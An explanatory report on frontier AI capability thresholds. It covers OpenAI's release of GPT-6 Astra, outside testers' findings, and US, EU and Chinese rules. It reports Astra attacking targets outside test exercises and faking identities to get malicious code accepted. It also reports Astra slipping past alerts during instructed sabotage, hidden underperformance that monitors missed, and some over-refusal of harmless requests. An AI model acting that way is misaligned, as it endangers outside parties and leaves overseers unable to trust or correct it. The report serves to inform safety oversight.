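The first protection against misuse is the model's own training. On a set of hacking requests written to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that the requests came partly from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so the comparison favors Astra. To check that the improvement was real, OpenAI took half of the requests from an automated attacker it had not used in training. The figures do not include the effect of the filters that surround the released model.

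OpenAI then attacked the whole system, including those filters. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is good evidence that Astra is hard to jailbreak, but OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks.

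For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting in which it also refuses much ordinary security work. This lets the company respond to suspicion without banning the customer.

A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is exceeding its instructions, for example by copying private data or deleting files, and it can pause or end the conversation. But it runs while the model is working, so Astra may do harm before the monitor steps in. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the work.

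OpenAI also delayed wider use by its own staff. Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and only a limited group could use it at first. OpenAI based the customer monitor on the one it was already running internally, so this period also tested the public safeguards.

### Release in stages

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. The Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. Both had access to an internal Safeguards Report. The public saw a summary that left out details that might help attackers.

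The release did not give everyone the abilities that had earned the rating. Advanced security work was at first open only to a small group of testers, and then to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of the Daybreak programme. OpenAI's figures show how different the two kinds of access are:

| Security task | Astra with ordinary access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
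| Carry out authorised test attacks | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests. Defenders need some of the same abilities as attackers, because a company with thousands of reported flaws has to find out which ones are dangerous.

An attacker who steals a trusted customer's account may get far more help than one who tries to jailbreak the public model. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. Its threat model also covers trusted users who go beyond their approved work.

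OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the models businesses can buy off the shelf are deliberately kept a step behind what the developers know their models can do.

After the launch, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It rated both High for cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. On 29 September it added a section to Astra's system card on always-on agents that run on the model. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model listed in its *Safety* newsroom. Under the framework, OpenAI needs new reports if it changes how it offers a model so much that the old ones no longer apply.

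### What government and outside testers found

OpenAI gave several outside organisations access before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how Astra behaves and how easily people can follow its reasoning. Apollo Research looked for deception, and SecureBio tested the biology safeguards. Gray Swan tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in material it would read. OpenAI reported these comparisons in the system card:

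| Tester | What it measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | False data labels in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Gray Swan | Hijacking attempts that succeed within 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| SecureBio | Harmful biology requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio | Harmless biology requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| UK AISI | Instructions about its own reasoning that the model followed | 48% | 93% |
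| UK AISI | Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Astra does better in the first three rows. SecureBio's results also show the usual drawback of stronger filters, since the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1% to almost 5%. Astra does worse in both of AISI's comparisons, which mean that people can learn less about it by reading its reasoning.

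AISI's most worrying finding was about how Astra behaved in very difficult simulated security exercises that seemed to have been left connected to the internet by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Sometimes it invented identities and made legitimate contributions to a software project so that the maintainers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

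All of these attacks were simulated. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it, so it might behave better on a live network. AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior. A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation could do damage, and AISI noted that models from other developers had made that mistake in earlier incidents.

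OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra respected its limits. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting target beside hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI's test had a similar purpose, but its results differed because the temptations were different. A rate of zero in one test is therefore weak evidence about situations the test didn't include.

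Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving such findings out of its launch announcement, which presented Astra as far better behaved than its predecessor. OpenAI did publish them in the much longer system card, but people who read only the announcement would have got a more favourable picture of the model than the Safety Advisory Group could have had.

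Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that, under its test conditions, they are not substantial evidence that the model is safe or unsafe. Apollo had three days for testing. Mentions that Astra might be in a test appeared in 41.1% of samples at one high level of effort and 50.6% at the highest. AISI also ran short of time and could not finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

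### Weaker monitoring of the model's reasoning

Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of bad intentions, which are hard to detect from actions alone. A deliberate mistake may look just like an accidental one unless the model has written down its plan.

OpenAI conceded at launch that this kind of monitoring works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes shorter reasoning, often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and has more control over what it writes. In one test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and it carried out some successful attacks with no written reasoning.

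The consequences depend on what else a monitor can see. When monitors could read Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, they caught every attack in that test. In a different test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems. A specialised monitor with a full view caught nearly all the attempts. But Astra sometimes avoided setting off the top-priority alert, which calls in the security team, in the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses.

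Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately made worse, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none from either model, even when it could see the models' actions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

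This weakens the ratings that rest on low scores, because a model can fake a low score. OpenAI used low scores to conclude that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI research, so those ratings now depend partly on trust in the model's honesty. Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity is unaffected, because a high score shows that a model has an ability. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra faked low scores, and in the dangerous-knowledge test, the model did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI merely told it about the monitor.

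OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better aligned. It replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra more often showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

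This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Some of the fall in flags could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It didn't state the limit, and its table has no threshold for how well people can monitor a model.

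### What the table changed

The table most clearly affected timing. Because Astra might be Critical and not just High, OpenAI had to protect it throughout development. From 7 August, it applied the strictest security to all work with Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. The table also gave OpenAI a definite question to investigate and a reason to tell the public about an unfinished product.

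The table's contribution to the delay is harder to determine. OpenAI had paused training because of the Hugging Face break-in, and it might have tightened its security just as much without a rating. OpenAI cited both developments, along with fast progress in its research, as reasons to slow down.

OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards, but this rule had less effect than its wording suggests. In August, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest. It had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient, so the rule never required a halt.

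OpenAI can defend this sequence because it acted on a suspicion, which is safer than waiting for proof, and the rule requires it only to *specify* the safeguards before resuming. But it set out its requirements in a series of announcements instead of updating the framework first. When OpenAI declared that Astra had met those requirements, outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

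The table leaves out much of what made the release safer. It doesn't cover a separate tier of access for defenders, how many jailbreak attempts a Critical model should withstand, or what to do when a government tester finds that the model sometimes attacks the wrong target. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership had to weigh all of this themselves, and a different group could have followed the same table and delayed the release another month.

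### Decisions made outside any table

The safeguards OpenAI published in November apply regardless of a model's rating. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Stopping rules have also become more automatic. 日本時事新聞 reports that if OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job. According to OpenAI, it had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access in September. The model's behavior led to that pause, not a new capability rating.

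OpenAI and Google have a cyber threshold. Anthropic's table has no cyber row, but the company has still restricted cyber-capable models. Futurum Group lists Anthropic's Glasswing beside OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's vetted access for defenders, so customers of all three companies face similar limits. However, outsiders can't learn from Anthropic's table what evidence would persuade the company to lift its limits.

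Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these steps. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development.

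Anthropic stopped general release of all its new frontier models, whatever their ratings. In one respect, this is stricter than anything OpenAI's table required for Astra, a Critical model that OpenAI released in less than four weeks because it judged the safeguards good enough. A capability level table sets a minimum, and a company can do more if it thinks that minimum is too low.

The pause on release doesn't stop Anthropic from using new models itself, which matters if the main danger is faster AI research or sabotage inside the company. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, which gives staff time to study the model's behaviour before it can influence its successors. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

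Amodei's essay also proposes principles for legislation and presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary steps towards them. The pause is therefore partly meant to show lawmakers that such restraint is practical. It could still reduce risk, but by less if competitors continue, and Anthropic may find it hard to sustain the pause when customers can buy similar models elsewhere.

Ending the pause will require another judgement. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic hasn't tied either decision to a published score, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that its filters must stop. If it resumes general release in the new year, outsiders will have to trust its judgement that the filters have improved enough.

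## How laws and government testers use the tables

Anthropic imposed that pause on itself. Governments in Europe and the United States now have some say over such decisions, but few have written capability thresholds of their own. Most require a company to publish a framework, choose its own thresholds and keep to them.

### How a voluntary table becomes a legal duty

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the United States.

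AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law doesn't specify what a model has to be able to do to reach a threshold, so OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Meta's threat scenarios could both satisfy it.

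The words "comply with" give the table its legal force. If a large developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. For example, if a framework requires two people to approve any access to a model's weights, a company that dropped this control could be breaking its framework. If it kept advertising the control, it could also be violating the ban on false statements.

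SB 53 also applies to models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how it deals with models that might get round oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. An unreleased model like the one Anthropic was reported to have this year could appear in such a summary, but the summaries are confidential.

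Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### California, New York and Illinois

Two other states have followed California closely, and both of their laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
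| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million, and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit |
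| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's law, which covered developers who had spent at least $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements for frameworks identical, but the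 wording differs slightly. In the text published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company must describe "in detail" how it handles its thresholds, while in California it must describe only how it approaches them. A regulator who finds a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" too vague would therefore have a better case in New York.

New York also has a permanent office for this work, inside its Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying a share of its costs. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the statement covers ownership and contact details, not the safety of the model. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

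The office opened registration on 10 November, according to a Chinese-language news report (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). The state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to assess advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. A week after registration opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York may therefore soon have staff who can check whether a company has published its thresholds and judge whether they are sensible.

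Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. It must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

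Such an audit should catch a company that skips a test it promised to run or releases a model before its safeguards are ready. It is less likely to catch a threshold that is too high, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework. A developer whose framework counts a model as dangerous only if it can build a weapon unaided could pass by following that rule exactly.

Other governments are considering audits too. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the US government license the auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. Illinois must also list any federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a company could then follow those instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. There is little to list so far, since 張 reports that Congress had passed no general rules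 for private AI systems as of 4 November.

### Incidents that the laws leave out

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
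- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Most near misses fall outside this list. If a thief copied the weights of a Critical model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the first heading until someone was hurt. By then, as Karnofsky's argument for early safeguards implies, nobody could recall the copies. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth heading, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to events that both states already count as incidents.

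### What counts as a catastrophe

California and New York also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's earlier definition required at least 100 deaths.

These figures are far below those that companies chose for themselves:

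| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, "catastrophic" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "severe" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's policy, "catastrophic" | No figure; generally existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | No figure |

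A nerve agent attack that killed 200 people would legally count as a catastrophe, but it would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework and would fall far short of what Anthropic considers a catastrophe. OpenAI's financial threshold is "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, it is 200 times the legal threshold.

In other ways the legal definition is narrower, because the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal gang used a model to attack a bank and directed it at every step, the attack would not meet the cyber part of the legal definition, however much the bank lost. Google's cyber threshold could still cover the model, because that threshold depends on how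 much the model helps.

The law also covers theft by deception, but only if the model acts without oversight and the $1 billion in losses comes from one incident. Meta's fraud scenario involves many victims losing smaller amounts, and a court might treat each loss as a separate incident. The law's definition doesn't mention faster AI research or political manipulation, but it does include nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved out of its main table.

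The laws also set a baseline by excluding risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer. This baseline is closer to Google's, a world without generative AI, than to a test of marginal risk. Because the exclusion concerns information, it is less clear how it applies to a model that uses public facts to work out why a particular experiment failed. Developers worry most about this kind of help.

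Neither law gives a probability, and neither does OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Until a court or regulator decides how likely a "material" risk has to be, each company has to interpret the term itself.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union gives companies more instructions on how to build a table. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act's compute threshold for systemic risk is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reported that the EU threshold covered all the frontier models of the time.

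The Act states the duties in general terms, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the detail. A group of experts wrote its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

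Under the Code, a company defines risk tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. The company also writes acceptance criteria, which set how much risk it will accept. Before release, it estimates the risks of the finished model and compares them with the tiers and criteria. It should go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the commitment applies to further development and use of a model as well as to putting it on the market.

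The Code also requires a safety margin. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the margin has to allow for gaps in a company's tests and for the chance that people will get round its safeguards. A company with an adequate margin would treat a model just below a tier as having reached it, and assume that some jailbreaks will get past its filters. The Code thus requires the kind of caution that Anthropic and OpenAI showed when they gave models precautionary ratings in 2025.

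CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance stops a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. This helps, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. A company that set a lenient limit a year early could follow it and still be unsafe. Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators have the best claim to choose that limit, but the Code doesn't let them.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market, and must reassess their framework at least once a year, according to the law firm BCLP. The AI Office can read the company's reasoning in the report, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model.

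The AI Office gained its main powers after the duties it enforces took effect. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

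The EU's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers than the American states' laws do. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the highest European fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. California's law also allows only financial penalties when a company breaks its own framework, while the AI Act expressly allows a regulator to order a model off the market.

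### OpenAI's table in legal form

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet these requirements. It serves as the company's official framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. Comparing the two documents shows how OpenAI adapted its table for regulators.

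| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words, and a new Tier 1 for weaker models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words, and a new Tier 1 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Part of the weapons category, but the tiers above the lowest describe only biological and chemical threats |
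| AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | No threshold of its own | Three tiers, which are mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | None | A category with no tiers |

OpenAI's definition of harm changed a great deal when it adopted the legal figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, although its wording mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks barely changed. OpenAI originally set those thresholds to prevent thousands of deaths, and now uses them to identify a risk of more than 50 deaths.

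OpenAI could defend this. A model that can't help a novice make a weapon probably can't help one kill 50 people with it, so the same level of ability might be the right threshold for both. The defence is weaker for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model may give "material technical assistance" to attackers who use known methods, and OpenAI's examples include campaigns against several organisations. Such an attack could plausibly cost more than $1 billion without any new technique. OpenAI would then have to argue that the attack fell outside the legal definition, perhaps because people had directed it, or that the model had not contributed materially.

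The tiers for loss of control are the most useful addition, since they fill a gap in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Tier 2 if it is broadly as effective as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

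OpenAI later found that a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning missed most of the model's deliberate underperformance, but monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all its attempts at sabotage. Applying Tier 2 to Astra means deciding whether these mixed results amount to "reliably" avoiding detection, so the legal tier leaves as much to judgement as the voluntary table does.

OpenAI left the row for manipulation empty. It believes that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than tests before release, and it says its approach is still exploratory. OpenAI may be right about monitoring, but the Code's method requires comparing a model with something measurable, and without a tier OpenAI has nothing to compare it with. The AI Office's response will show how strictly it reads the Code.

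The cyber row of OpenAI's legal table has a different gap. Its highest tier, Tier 3, has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, which Astra met in September. The table therefore has no higher tier that would require more for a model better at hacking than Astra.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, but the Governance Framework has no equivalent rule for Tier 3. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards, and a model with acceptable risk may go on to further development and internal use. OpenAI named the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so the duty to comply applies most clearly to the less strict document. California's ban on misleading statements may still cover what OpenAI says in the Preparedness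 Framework.

In return, OpenAI takes on some duties that the older framework lacks. It will decide at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the framework for European purposes, so a European regulator knows whom to question.

### What government testers can and can't do

Some governments also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within a government department, tests models' laboratory knowledge and behaviour. It is not a regulator. It tests by agreement with developers and can't block a release.

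A government tester's results affect a rating only through the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group weighs them with its other evidence, and no rule set how much AISI's findings on Astra should count. This arrangement lets the company share confidential details and fix problems before launch, but the company also decides how to respond to bad results and often how much time the testers get.

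According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, the American testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre, a division of the Commerce Department, recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research on models. Its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the White House connection might bring it more money and attention.

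President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

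All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing or approval requirement. Compared with a full if-then commitment, the government has set the condition but left out most of the required response. A developer whose model qualifies has no duty under the order to add filters, protect the weights or delay a public launch.

The threshold is also hard to assess from outside. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had settled the details by 3 August, but the official did not explain which measures it would use or how it would report results. The White House still had not published the testing framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train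 on them and attackers could learn from them. But those reasons don't obviously apply to a general description of the threshold, and OpenAI publishes one for its Critical level.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. This seems a sensible remedy for errors in testing, although the public would still have to trust the threshold without being able to check it.

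A second federal initiative, a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to keep to it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The CBS News headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), describes the accord's status fairly well. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were complying, ABC News reported.

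### China's official grading

China's government has also published principles for grading AI risk. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre released in September 2025, grades risk by an AI system's capability, the setting in which people use it, and how widely they use it. The yellow and red lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are separate and unofficial.

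Capability is only one of the three factors, so the same model could get a high grade in a power station and a low one in a video game. This works well for accidents and everyday harms, where the setting matters most, but less well for weapons, because someone who wants advice on a pathogen can ask for it in almost any setting. The framework is guidance, so a company doesn't face a fine simply for ignoring a grade.

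Chinese authorities control releases in another way. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI that can influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. These checks focus on forbidden content, so a model that passes may still have the dangerous capabilities that capability level tables cover.

### Who should set the thresholds

Governments have divided the work with companies in different ways:

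| Government | What it sets | What it leaves to companies |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Which models pose systemic risk, and how tiers must work | The tiers, and how much risk is acceptable |
| California, New York and Illinois | Which developers are large enough, and what counts as a catastrophe | Capability thresholds and safeguards |
| US federal government | A secret threshold for hacking ability | All other thresholds, and whether to take part |
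| United Kingdom | No thresholds | All thresholds, and whether to give testers access |
| China | General principles for grading risk | How to apply those principles to a model |

Only the US federal government sets a specific capability threshold itself, but it does not require safeguards for models that reach it. The governments with real penalties let companies set their own thresholds.

The best argument for leaving the tables to the companies is that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. Anthropic has already reworded its threshold for AI research twice since February. If a legislature had copied the February wording into a statute, correcting that wording might have taken a year or more. Companies also know their own models best, and a testing centre with $10 million a year could hardly set thresholds for an industry that spends far more than that on a single model. The states have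 kept some flexibility even in the parts they did write. For example, California's technology department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

One argument for having governments set thresholds is that most of the people at risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. A company that sets its own limit decides how much danger strangers will face in return for its product. A government threshold would also apply to every developer, so a careful company would not lose business to a rival with a higher limit. For some threats, only a government has the information needed to set a threshold. OpenAI, for example, has no nuclear threshold partly because the expertise is classified.

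張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise that their companies would automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

Making companies follow their own tables also has a drawback, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less or to word its promises so that they are hard to break. This effect may be weak because the fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer with the fullest duties. But small fines also do less to make a company keep an expensive promise. Raising the fines without setting a minimum for the thresholds would strengthen both the incentive to keep promises and the incentive to weaken them.

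The European method could avoid some of this, because the company proposes the tiers and a regulator with power over the model can challenge them. New York could do something similar if its office uses the new research centre to question weak thresholds. Both approaches would need officials who understand the tests well enough to disagree with the companies that ran them.

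## How the tables have been changed and whether they bind their authors

If an official challenges a company's table, the company can rewrite it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI has rewritten its framework once and has promised to do so again. Some revision is reasonable, because nobody in 2023 knew how to test for most of these dangers, but changes a company made when a model was close to the old threshold deserve suspicion.

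### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's first table had four levels in each domain, and in April 2025 the company kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said it wanted clear thresholds tied to specific duties. This is a fair reason, since the 2023 rules already allowed it to release any model that scored medium or below after safety measures. But the public could see from a medium rating that a model was moving up the scale. With two levels, a model just short of High gets the same rating as one far below it, and readers have to look in the test scores to tell them apart. OpenAI has since brought back a lower tier, but only in the framework it wrote for regulators.

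OpenAI removed persuasion in the same revision, on the grounds that it did not fit the new criteria. Because the criteria and the removal appeared together, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the decision or justified it afterwards.

The 2025 framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI presents the clause as a response to changes in the industry. A sceptic would point out that OpenAI would be making all these judgements itself while losing customers to a less careful competitor. The duty to announce the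 adjustment is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it.

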